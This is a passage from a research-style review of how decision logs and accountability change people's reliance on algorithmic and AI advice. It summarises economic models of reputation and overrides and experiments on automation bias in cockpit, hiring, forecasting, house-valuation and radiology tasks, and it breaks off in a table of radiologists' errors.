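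In Weitzner's example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Unskilled workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. The workers' overall accuracy is about 58.5%, which is lower than the algorithm's and almost exactly what it would be without the algorithm. If everyone used the algorithm efficiently, accuracy would be 61%.

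The result is less bleak when workers differ more in skill. If skilled workers are 90% accurate, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 55%, Weitzner's equations imply that unskilled workers follow the algorithm in about 35% of disagreements. Overall accuracy is then about 75%, above the algorithm's 70% but below the 80% that efficient use would bring.

The illustration treated the image cost $k$ as fixed. In Weitzner's model it depends on what other workers do, because following the algorithm looks worse when skilled workers override it often. If the algorithm becomes less accurate, skilled workers disagree with it more often, so an override becomes a better sign of skill and unskilled workers have more reason to override too. A bank with mediocre software might therefore see more bad overrides than the software's errors alone would explain.

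There is some evidence that $k$ is above zero. Weitzner cites a 2013 study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. In a field experiment, Almog (2026), *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found that freelancers switched to an AI's answer less often when an evaluator could see the switch (26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5%).

Weitzner expects the distortion to be small when people make many decisions, because the firm soon learns from the results who is skilled. That should limit the problem among bank loan officers. But he also assumes that the manager always learns the outcome, and a bank doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. An unskilled officer who wants to look independent could override the AI's "approve" recommendations with little risk of being proved wrong. Concern for his image and fear of blame would then both push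 him towards rejecting applicants.

Weitzner considers several remedies and doubts most of them. If only the worker saw the algorithm's forecast, the manager couldn't compare it with the worker's, but firms would be tempted to look at it later. If the worker had to commit to a forecast before seeing the algorithm's, he would forecast honestly but couldn't benefit from the advice. A long-term wage that didn't depend on performance would remove the motive to show off but might attract mostly unskilled workers.

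### Skilled people who avoid useful tools

In Weitzner's model, skilled workers do no harm because their own judgment is better than the algorithm's. In Dai and Singh (2020), *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, it is the skilled experts who make worse choices to protect their reputation. A doctor examines a patient, forms an opinion and decides whether to order a test, which could be an AI tool. The test shows the patient's true condition, but it costs the patient money and is inconvenient. The doctor cares about the patient and about what colleagues think of his ability, because they refer patients to him and can see from shared medical records whether he ordered the test.

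A test helps a skilled doctor's patients less, because the doctor's unaided opinion is already good. Skilled doctors can therefore distinguish themselves by skipping it. Dai and Singh find only one kind of equilibrium in which the two types behave visibly differently: the skilled doctor skips the test and the unskilled one orders it. The skilled doctor skips it even for some patients who would be better off with it.

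A skilled doctor skips a useful test to show skill only when reputation matters a moderate amount. Suppose the test is worth 2 to a skilled doctor's patient and 6 to an unskilled doctor's patient, after its cost, and the doctor cares as much about the patient's gain as the patient does. If a reputation for skill is worth 1 to the doctor, both types order the test. If it is worth 4, only the skilled doctor skips it, and his patient loses 2. If it is worth 8, the unskilled doctor would want to skip it too, so colleagues could no longer tell from a skipped test who is skilled.

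Dai and Singh find that more altruistic doctors may skip more tests, and the same numbers show why. If doctors care more about their patients, so that reputation matters half as much in comparison, the 8 becomes 4. Unskilled doctors then order the test, which makes skipping it a convincing sign of skill again. Dai and Singh also find that paying doctors for tests, or making them more afraid of lawsuits, can lead them to skip more tests.

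Dai and Singh's model applies most directly to software that staff consult only when they choose to. If a bank's log recorded each time an officer asked for the software's opinion, good officers might stop asking to avoid looking less skilled. Showing every officer the recommendation would remove this motive, since seeing it would no longer reveal anything about the officer. Officers could still override the advice to look skilled, which is the problem Weitzner describes. Dai and Singh also assume that the test is always right, which makes skipping it look more wasteful than it would be with fallible software.

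### Attention, effort and stress

None of these models lets people choose how carefully they examine a case. In Dai and Singh's model, doctors decide whether to order a test, but the accuracy of their own opinion is fixed. In practice a log could change how carefully people look. Suppose the software is right in 80% of cases, and reading the file shows Anna that its chance of being right is 35% in a quarter of cases and 95% in the rest. If her threshold is 0.5, she reads the file, overrides the software in that quarter, and is wrong 12.5% of the time. If blame lowers her threshold to 0.25, she would never override, so she has no reason to read the file, and the bank's error rate rises to 20%. She would also stop noticing problems that nobody had asked her to look for, so an economist who assumed that she still read every file would underestimate the bank's loss.

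If a log instead made her read more carefully, her threshold might stay the same while her judgment of $p$ improved. Stress doesn't fit easily into the models either, because they treat observation as a penalty attached to certain choices. An officer anxious about surveillance might make more mistakes across all her cases, including those where she agrees with the software.

### Data that would distinguish the explanations

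Researchers can't separate blame from image concern using the override rate alone, because the two effects can cancel out, as they did in the illustration. They would need people's own judgments, ideally with a stated confidence, before and after they see the advice, and tasks where the correct answer becomes known whichever option people choose. They could then estimate each person's threshold and check whether the overrides that a log adds or removes were correct.

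If fear of blame drives the change, a log should mostly remove overrides by people who had useful information but weren't certain. Promising not to punish honest mistakes should bring those overrides back. If people are trying to look skilled, a log should add overrides, mostly wrong ones, by the less able staff. Hiding the software's recommendation from the manager should remove these added overrides. Hiding it would help less with officers in Prat's situation, because the manager would still see their answers and could associate one answer with skill. For them, the manager would need to see only whether they were right. If a log mainly makes people read more carefully, their overrides should become more accurate and they should spend more time on the files.

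Researchers could also ask managers how they think a good officer uses the software. In Prat's model, officers give the answer that managers expect from skilled people, and in Weitzner's, unskilled workers override because managers expect skilled people to override. A log of overrides would probably produce conformity in a bank where managers think good officers rarely disagree with the software, and it could produce unnecessary overrides in a bank where managers admire independence.

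## Experiments on being judged by process or by outcome

A manager who wants to use a decision log to find good loan officers has to choose what to score. Suppose Boris approves a loan that the software recommended declining, and the borrower defaults. Under outcome accountability, Boris has to answer for the default. Under process accountability, he has to answer for how he decided, for example whether he read the bank statements and had good grounds to expect repayment.

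Many researchers recommend process accountability, and most experiments favour it. But its advantage depends on the task and on how long people work at it. In a ten-month experiment with over a thousand people, outcome accountability did better. None of these experiments involved advice from AI, so they are relevant to a log only insofar as its readers choose to score people's process or outcomes.

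### Why researchers came to prefer process accountability

In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates made one of the early comparisons of process and outcome accountability, using a task in which participants judged other people's attitudes. According to de Langhe's 2011 dissertation, *Contingencies*, participants who answered for their process made more consistent and better calibrated judgments than those who answered for their results. Good calibration means that when someone says she is 70% sure, she is right about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which gives him a reason to try but doesn't tell him how to do it.

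Later studies mostly had similar results. In a 2002 experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo, participants judged managers' leadership potential from an interview. Participants who had to answer for their process judged more accurately, and the researchers could explain this by their attentiveness, measured by signs such as posture and note-taking. Doney and Armstrong surveyed purchasing professionals in 1996 and found that those who had to answer for their process put more effort into gathering and analysing information, while answering for outcomes was not associated with more effort. The survey can't show that answering for process caused the extra effort, since careful firms might both ask for explanations and hire careful buyers.

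In a prominent study, Simonson and Staw found that people held accountable for their process put less money into a failing project than people held accountable for its results. Sluga notes that other researchers recently failed to replicate this finding.

The best-known explanation for the advantage of process accountability is stress. People control how they reach a decision but only partly control how it turns out, so outcome accountability may make them anxious and narrow their attention. Sluga found no evidence that stress produced any of the reported differences, and the only study he knew of that measured stress found similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

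The idea that process accountability makes people think more carefully has better support. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they made project funding decisions and found that they searched harder for information when they had to answer for their process. But Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, using a related method, found no difference in how much information people looked at. People might look at the same amount of information but use it better.

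The two groups in these experiments often differ in more than whether they are judged by process or by outcome. In some studies, participants under outcome accountability never explain anything to anyone, while in others they write a report defending their results. Some of the advantage of process accountability could therefore come from having to explain oneself. Sluga also reports a suggestion that researchers may have worded the process instructions more kindly, so that participants felt trusted. In that case, a bank that reads officers' reasons can't expect the same benefit if it introduces the practice as a search for mistakes.

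### Simple and complex tasks

De Langhe tested whether process accountability helps with every kind of judgment. He asked 131 students to predict how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones came in two colours and two shapes, with four or five buttons. Each student made 120 predictions and saw the phone's actual popularity score after each one. De Langhe told some students that he would interview them afterwards and score how well they justified their strategy, and told the others that only their accuracy would count. All signed a form allowing other participants and instructors to see their score.

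In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity:

$$P = 1 + 3C_1 + 2C_2 + C_3$$

Here each $C$ is 1 if the phone has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and de Langhe added a small random error. In the complex version, he transformed the score:

$$P' = 7 - \tfrac{2}{3}(P-4)^2$$

Phones with all three features or none now scored 1, and phones with one or two scored up to 7. No single feature made a phone more or less popular on average, so students had to learn which combinations were popular.

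Process accountability reduced errors in the simple task but made no difference in the complex one. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 87 students. In its simple task, the average error was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, on a scale from 0 to 10. A third experiment with 86 students used only a simple task, and the gap was larger, 1.38 compared with 1.71. Both gaps are about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

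De Langhe's explanation is that process accountability encourages people to look for rules about individual features, which work only if each feature has a steady effect. People can also judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. This also works when features matter in combination, but process accountability did not make students rely on it more. In the third experiment, de Langhe fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to every student's answers. Students held accountable for their process used feature rules more, and this accounted for their better predictions. Process accountability mainly helped students who described themselves as less inclined to analytical thinking, as the others seem to have looked for rules anyway.

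In lending, a missed payment may raise the risk of default by a similar amount for most applicants, whereas a short employment history may be worrying in a 50-year-old and normal in a 22-year-old. De Langhe's results suggest that asking Boris to justify his method would help him weigh missed payments but wouldn't help much with employment histories. Officers may well be most useful when the software has missed an unusual combination of facts about an applicant, and the experiments give little reason to expect that asking officers to justify their method would help in those cases.

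*Contingencies*, a summary by de Langhe's research institute, ERIM, concludes that judging decision makers by outcomes is justified because most business problems are complex and nonlinear. The experiments support a weaker claim, that process and outcome accountability work equally well on complex tasks. The students also learned the right answer within seconds, whereas a bank that relied on outcomes would have to wait months or years for them.

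Sluga repeated de Langhe's phone task and again found some sign that process accountability improved performance, but the effects were about half the size and the statistical evidence was much less clear. Students under process accountability could also describe the task's rules somewhat better but, unlike in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's work, they were not better calibrated. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* also raises some doubt about the mechanism, because it found that people's strategies stayed the same.

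### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, followed 1,850 volunteers through a forecasting tournament from August 2014 to June 2015. The volunteers estimated the probability of events such as the World Health Organization confirming a case of Ebola in the European Union by a certain date. The tournament had 137 questions, and forecasters could update each answer until the question was settled.

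All 1,850 took the same training in forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their process, their accuracy or both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Giving a 75% chance to an event that happens scores $(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

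The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's three earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, clicking on news stories and including links in written explanations. The other half came from a separate group of trained forecasters, who rated how useful each explanation was and how well its writer had applied the training. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation. The researchers told forecasters roughly how the activity score worked but not which activities counted, which would have made the score harder to game.

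| Forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Chance that a reader who saw an explanation changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both, weighted equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability gave the most accurate forecasts, and its lead over process accountability was larger for questions asked later in the season. The difference in the group averages was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and the difference for individuals was smaller still. The average forecaster's Brier score was only 0.018 worse under process accountability, and there was no significant difference on a second measure of accuracy. The individual result is more relevant to a bank, since a loan officer usually decides alone. Early in the season, individuals did about equally well under both kinds of accountability, so an experiment lasting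 an afternoon would probably have missed the difference.

Chang and colleagues think that outcome accountability left people free to experiment and find out which methods worked, while process accountability kept them attached to the recommended ones. Still, in all three groups, the forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more were more accurate. Differences in feedback could also explain part of the gap. Forecasters under outcome accountability received an accuracy score whenever a question was settled, about three times a month. Those under process accountability learned the outcomes but received detailed accuracy scores only after the season ended.

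Accountability of either kind seemed to be much better than none. A separate group with no accountability scored 0.41, worse than the 0.28 scored by similar volunteers who were accountable for outcomes. Chang and colleagues warn that these groups were not well matched. The group without accountability also received no feedback, so the comparison can't show whether people did better because someone was judging them or because they could see their mistakes. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on very random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

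People under process accountability wrote explanations that were about a quarter more likely to change a reader's forecast than those written under outcome accountability. Readers who changed their forecasts moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. In a bank, a safety team could learn more from officers who expect someone to assess their reasons, but a manager who reads the same reasons might overrate an officer who writes well.

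The tournament was a good setting for learning from outcomes because forecasters answered many questions, each with a clear answer within months. A loan officer gets her results late or not at all. If she learned little from them, outcome accountability would lose the advantage that Chang and colleagues credit it with, but she would still worry about being blamed for bad luck.

### Following rules too closely or not closely enough

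Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two mistakes people make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. Chang and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, draw on this research to explain their own results. People who answer for following well-defined guidelines tend to conform because it takes little effort and, if things go badly, they can say they did what good practice required. People who answer only for results have no such excuse. They may struggle at first in an unfamiliar task, but over time they are freer to find something better than the standard practice.

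An older experiment shows how outcome accountability can lead people to depart from a useful rule too often. Arkes and colleagues (1986), as de Langhe describes their study, asked participants to judge from students' grades in three courses whether they had graduated with honours. They told participants that guessing "honours" for anyone with at least two A's and "not honours" for everyone else would be right 70% of the time. Participants who were rewarded for accuracy departed from this rule more often and did worse than those who weren't. If someone departs from the rule in a fifth of cases, and is no better than chance at choosing which ones, she is right in only $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of cases.

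Loan officers with good software could make the same mistake. An officer whose bonus depends on her accuracy may override a recommendation she has no good reason to doubt, hoping to do better. Having to explain her method might stop her, because a hunch is hard to justify in writing. But it might also make her drop a sound objection that is difficult to put into words.

Whether process accountability protects independent judgment depends on what the bank counts as good process. If its guidelines tell officers to give the software's recommendation due weight, the safest way to comply is to accept it, whereas guidelines that tell officers to check the applicant's income before looking at the recommendation require them to form their own view. Sluga cites research by Patil's group in which people held to a specific process standard that was wrong for the task did worse than people judged by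 outcome. A bank with outdated lending guidelines could have the same problem, because officers would follow them faithfully and explain their decisions well even when the decisions were bad.

Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best in jobs where standard practices reliably produce good results. They also point out that algorithms tend to outperform people in these jobs, and that the more precisely an organisation can specify good process, the more easily it can automate the work. Once a bank has automated such work, the cases left to its officers will tend to be those where the guidelines help least.

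### Three ways to score a log

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that most real accountability systems judge people by a mix of process and outcome. Many banks, however, might start with the number of overrides because it is the easiest figure to get from a log, though it measures neither.

| What the manager scores | What this judges | How an officer could improve her score without deciding better |
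|---|---|---|
| How many of her overrides turned out wrong | Outcome | Override only when she is nearly certain, or when nobody will learn the result |
| Whether she examined the evidence | Process | Open more documents and write longer reasons |
| How often she overrode the software | Agreement with the software | Accept every recommendation |

Counting wrong overrides leaves out the bad recommendations that officers accepted, so an officer who never overrides the software gets a perfect score. A fairer outcome score would cover every decision whose result the bank knows, whether or not the officer agreed with the software. It would still leave out the good applicants whom officers wrongly declined.

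Outcome scores are also unreliable when they rest on a few cases. Suppose Anna and Boris each override the software ten times, and the bank eventually learns every result. Each of Anna's overrides has a 20% chance of being wrong, and each of Boris's has a 40% chance. There is still about a 22% chance that Boris has no more wrong overrides than Anna. If the bank used the number of wrong overrides in appraisals, it would regularly fail to reward the better officer, and both would learn that their appraisals depend heavily on luck.

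To score process, someone has to read the entries and judge whether the officer looked at the right evidence and weighed it sensibly. This protects Boris if he made a good decision and was unlucky. It also takes much longer than counting, and an ordinary log may not contain enough information. A bank could save time by counting the documents an officer opened or the minutes she spent, much as Chang and colleagues counted clicks and links. But those activities had predicted accuracy for three years, and the forecasters judged on them were still less accurate than those who answered for outcomes. A bank that hadn't checked whether opening more documents goes with better lending could be rewarding officers for activity unrelated to good decisions.

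Evaluating people by their process could penalise good judgment. Sluga reviews research showing that simple rules that ignore most of the available information can predict at least as well as methods that use all of it. An experienced officer might rightly decide most cases from two or three facts. A reviewer who equates good process with thoroughness would mark her down, and she might start opening files she doesn't need.

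Reviewers may also judge others differently depending on whether they are themselves accountable for their process or for their outcomes. In *The Impact of Accountability on Judgments of Ethical Decisions*, Silva and Simões describe an experiment with 251 people. Participants accountable for their process judged other people's ethically dubious decisions more severely than those accountable for outcomes, though only for some kinds of consequences. Loan decisions are rarely unethical, but a manager who has to justify her reviews to an auditor might be stricter with her officers than one who doesn't.

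A bank can count how often loan officers override the software without knowing how the loans turned out or how the officers reached their decisions, so judging officers by that count rewards them simply for agreeing. Setting a minimum number of overrides, perhaps to reassure a regulator, would reward them for disagreeing instead. An officer short of the minimum at the end of the month could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

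## Laboratory studies of accountable people using automated aids

The forecasters and students in the experiments on process and outcome accountability had no automated advice. Experiments that gave people an automated aid and held only some of them accountable have had mixed results. Students who had to answer for their accuracy checked the aid more and made fewer mistakes. Airline pilots who expected an interview about their use of automation did no better than other pilots. Later experiments haven't settled whether accountability helps.

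### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early work came from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka describes the kind of task they gave students in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Students used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched gauges that could drift into a red zone. Half of the 80 students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

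Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct answer was on the screen.

The students acted on the aid's mistakes even though they underestimated its accuracy. It announced 94% of the events, and its instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated these rates at about 81% and 82%.

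Students who had the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who didn't. If accountability made people so wary that they ignored the aid, they would do worse overall. To improve their performance, it would have to make them check the aid and still follow it when it was right.

People who share a task with colleagues often feel less responsible for it, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine. Skitka and Mosier therefore had reason to think that making people answer for the result could restore their sense of responsibility. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested this idea on two groups in a simulated cockpit. Participants who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias. The wording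 does not make clear whether the researchers had made these participants accountable or the participants simply felt that way, a distinction that became important when the team tested pilots.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a larger test with students in 2000. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) report in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making* that the researchers made some students feel accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance, and did not make others feel accountable. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid against other information more often. They also missed fewer events that the aid did not announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Mosier and colleagues report no such benefit for students accountable for speed.

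The result for speed matters for logs that contain time stamps. If Boris thinks his manager will look mainly at how many applications he processes, the log gives him no more reason to question the software.

The extra checking didn't slow the students down, probably because they only had to look at a gauge. The gauge settled the question, so accountable students could easily get the right answer. Checking a loan recommendation can mean reading three months of bank statements, and even then Boris may not know whether the recommendation is right.

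Wilkins reports that Shah and Bliss (2017) also found fewer errors of both kinds among accountable people supervising an automated system. He quotes the 2000 paper's definition of accountability as pressure to attend to more information and combine it in more complicated ways. This definition includes the effect that the experiments were supposed to test. Employees can know they will have to justify themselves and still pay no more attention than before, as some later studies suggest.

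### Airline pilots who felt accountable

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional airline pilots flying a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers told one group that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automated systems, collect data on their performance and ask them to justify their strategies in an interview afterwards. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down. For this group, they also switched off the monitors at the observation station and didn't mention an interview.

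Mosier and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two groups of pilots. They then sorted the pilots by how accountable the pilots said they felt. Those with an "internalized perception" of accountability were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors.

The second finding is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that an organisation should get its staff to feel accountable. The researchers chose at random which pilots would expect an interview, but they couldn't choose which pilots would feel accountable. Suppose that 20 of 40 pilots are conscientious by temperament. They check 80% of the aid's instructions and feel accountable whatever anyone tells them. The other 20 check 40% and don't feel accountable. If the researchers split the pilots at random, each group will have about 10 of each kind.

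| How the researchers divide the pilots | Share of instructions checked |
|---|---|
| Expected an interview | 60% |
| Expected no interview | 60% |
| Felt accountable | 80% |
| Did not feel accountable | 40% |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in the 1998 study, even though feeling accountable caused no checking in the example. Causation could also run the other way, if having just caught several errors made pilots more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

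Feeling accountable might still have an effect that the experiment failed to detect. Pilots answer for their flying every day, and a story about a broken computer probably can't undo years of that. If both groups felt about equally accountable, the experiment didn't really vary accountability. The result would still be relevant to logs, because announcing a log to experienced staff is also an attempt to make them feel more accountable than they already do. Anna, for example, may have answered to auditors for ten years before her bank installs a log.

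Experience didn't protect the pilots either. In the 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues note that more experienced pilots showed more automation bias.

The pilots' explanations of their decisions were also unreliable. Some remembered cues that had been absent but would normally accompany the problem the automation reported. An officer who writes down her reasons after a decision could honestly make the same mistake. If the software flagged a risk that usually comes from irregular income, she might wrongly record that the applicant's income was irregular.

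### Feeling responsible without checking more

In *Check the box!* (2023), a team at the University of Graz tested whether increasing people's sense of responsibility makes them check an automated aid. The 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, played human resources staff in a mock recruitment system. They had to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three errors for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

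A control group received basic instructions. Another group also read that similar systems had made errors, so they should check all the relevant information. A third group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

Participants who had read the statement about responsibility agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a scale from 1 to 5). But the two groups did not differ significantly in their clicks, the pages they opened or the time they spent, all of which the software recorded. A bank that asks officers to tick a box confirming that they reviewed the file should expect the same gap between what officers report and what they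 do.

The warning about errors worked somewhat better. People who read it opened an average of 15 detailed pages for the first job, against 8 in the control group, and looked further into the applicants' files for the second. The evidence is modest because most of the many measures showed no significant difference. The warning did not lead to better choices, but all three groups picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement.

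The null result for responsibility is also imprecise. For the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 fewer to 8 more. The control group opened only about 8, so the data can't rule out that responsibility nearly doubled the number. The researchers designed the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, and a sample of this size could easily miss a slight increase in how much staff check.

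The researchers suggest that people improve when they answer for their process but not when they answer for the outcome. This doesn't fit well, since they had told these participants to expect questions about their reasoning. Their other explanation, taken from Skitka's work, is more convincing. People in an experiment expect to be evaluated anyway, so the control group may have felt accountable too. Mosier's team staged a computer breakdown to avoid this problem.

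Other studies the researchers cite also suggest that staff need to learn how the machine fails. In another of Skitka's flight simulations, participants who learned about automation bias did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Working in pairs didn't help, which is a concern for banks that rely on a second signature. People who had seen a system fail during training also relied on it less later.

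The Graz researchers propose planting errors in a working system and pointing them out to staff who miss them. A bank that did this would also know the right answer to each planted case, which it doesn't for most real applications that officers decline, so it could tell which officers override the software when they should. The bank would have to make sure that no real applicant was affected, and officers would need to know that such tests happen, or they might see the tests as traps.

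### An interview after a game

Wilkins (2019) tested accountability with a computer program that worked alongside people rather than advising them. Each participant ran a simulated hospital, assigning doctors, nurses and surgeons to patients, while the program ran another. They could lend each other staff, and the program was designed to lend about as readily as the participant did. Half of the 40 participants read that they would have to justify their strategies to an expert in an interview afterwards. The researcher told the others that a hard drive had failed and no data were being collected, and left an unplugged drive beside the computer to make the story believable.

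| Average over 16 minutes | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated by both | 137.6 | 135.8 |

Accountable participants lent about 50% more staff, treated fewer patients themselves and enabled the agent to treat more. The joint total was about 1% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accountable participants didn't report a heavier workload and, if anything, felt less prepared to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that they took more time.

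Wilkins sees the extra lending as a sign that accountable participants cared more about the system as a whole. They may also have worried about how they would look to the expert, since it's easier to defend helping one's partner than keeping the nurses to oneself. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If the second is right, Anna might cooperate more with the software when she expects questions, without becoming a better lender. Lending nurses is also very different from accepting a recommendation, so this result is at most a hint about conformity.

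### Advice that is easy to defend

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, measured how far people moved towards an algorithm's advice. They wanted to learn about managers but recruited their 410 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant estimated the value of a house they imagined owning, received a lower estimate from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure. Some participants needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others had to report it on a business loan application, where a lender would presumably examine it.

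The measure was the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{adviser's estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 300,000 dollars, receives advice of 282,000 and settles on 291,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Like reliance, this weight can't be calculated without the person's first judgment, which an ordinary decision log doesn't record.

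When participants knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, those filling in a loan application gave its advice a weight of 0.72, compared with 0.53 for those deciding whether to sell. Telling participants that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate raised the weight to 0.65 for sellers but barely changed it for loan applicants, at 0.70. When the adviser was human, the same information raised loan applicants' reliance from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny notice that an algorithm with 90% accuracy is sometimes wrong, but more easily forgive a human adviser for being wrong as often.

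They also argue that people under scrutiny want to appear objective, and consider an algorithm less biased than a human. In a follow-up with 101 people, 54% chose the algorithm when they wanted an objective estimate, but 63% chose the human agent when they wanted an accurate one. The difference was statistically weak, but it suggests a motive for following the algorithm that has little to do with whether its advice is right. Boris may follow the software because he can later point to a neutral source, even if he suspects that a colleague would judge the case better.

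The experiment didn't vary accountability alone, because selling a house and applying for a loan differ in other ways. Loan applicants also reported only slightly more pressure to justify using the advice (3.82 against 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 7). No one knew the true value of the house, so the results can't show whether greater reliance produced better estimates.

Some evidence from auditing points the other way. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite research in which people preparing financial reports discounted an algorithm's advice more than a human's, especially when an inspection was likely. They also cite an audit study in which junior staff who knew their supervisor's view were more likely to provide evidence that fitted it. Both findings would fit Tetlock's acceptability heuristic if the preparers expected inspectors to distrust the algorithm.

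### Which of these resembles a log

The experiments made people accountable in quite different ways.

| Experiment | What accountable people expected | What the comparison group expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a cockpit task (2000) | To answer for accuracy or overall performance | To answer for nothing | More checking, fewer errors |
| Airline pilots (1998) | Monitoring, recorded data and an interview | No recorded data | No significant difference in performance |
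| Wilkins | An interview with an expert | No recorded data | More help for the agent, no clear gain in total |
| *Check the box!* | Legal responsibility and questions about their reasoning | Basic instructions only | No significant increase in checking |
| Aghazadeh and colleagues | A lender examining their estimate | A decision of their own | More reliance on an algorithm of unknown accuracy |

The pilot experiment is the closest to logging, because it involved professionals, monitoring and stored data. Wilkins's experiment resembles logging in that its comparison group believed nothing was being recorded. But accountable participants in both experiments expected a record and an interview together, so the results don't show what effect the record would have had alone. Logging always creates a record, but most entries never lead to an interview. If the prospect of an interview had little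 effect on the pilots, a log that hardly anyone reads might have even less. However, an officer has more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

The Graz researchers told people that they were responsible, which is more like a notice a bank might put on its login screen. Holding students accountable for accuracy is like scoring bank officers on results, except that the correct answers to the students' tasks were known immediately.

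None of these experiments made people explain themselves only when they rejected the aid's advice. A student in the cockpit task who wanted to look good had to get the answer right, whether or not that meant following the aid. But an officer who must log reasons only for overrides can avoid giving any by agreeing. The researchers could also see how participants had worked, such as which pages they opened, while an ordinary log records little of this.

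The aids were also much simpler than current AI systems. The researchers decided in advance when the cockpit aid would fail, which applicants the dashboard would misjudge and how far the house valuation would fall below the participant's own. A current system may support its recommendation with a fluent explanation that fits the facts in the file, and an officer has no gauge she knows to be right. She would have to find the flaw in the explanation herself, which takes more time and skill than the students needed. Accountability could make her willing to try, but it wouldn't give her the time or skill.

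## Experiments that varied whether the AI's advice or reliance on it would be seen

A few later experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the record itself than the pilot study or Wilkins's hospital game. In one, radiologists followed wrong AI advice somewhat more when they were told that the AI's results would be saved rather than deleted. In two others, people gave up their own answer for the AI's less often when someone would see how often they did so.

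### Saved and deleted results

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

They had no AI in the first session. In each of the other three, they believed they were testing a new AI program, but the researchers had made up its results. These were right for 78 of the X-rays, missed cancer in four and reported an abnormality in eight healthy patients. The result, "normal" or "abnormal", appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read it aloud over a video link.

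The AI's results were identical in all three sessions. In one session, the researchers said they would save the results, and in another they said they would delete them. The order of these two sessions varied between radiologists. In the last session, the researchers again said they would save the results, and they also drew a box around any area the AI supposedly found suspicious. The table covers only the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

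| | No AI | Results deleted | Results saved | Results saved, box drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded scans, when the AI called a healthy patient abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| Missed cancers, when the AI called a cancer patient normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |

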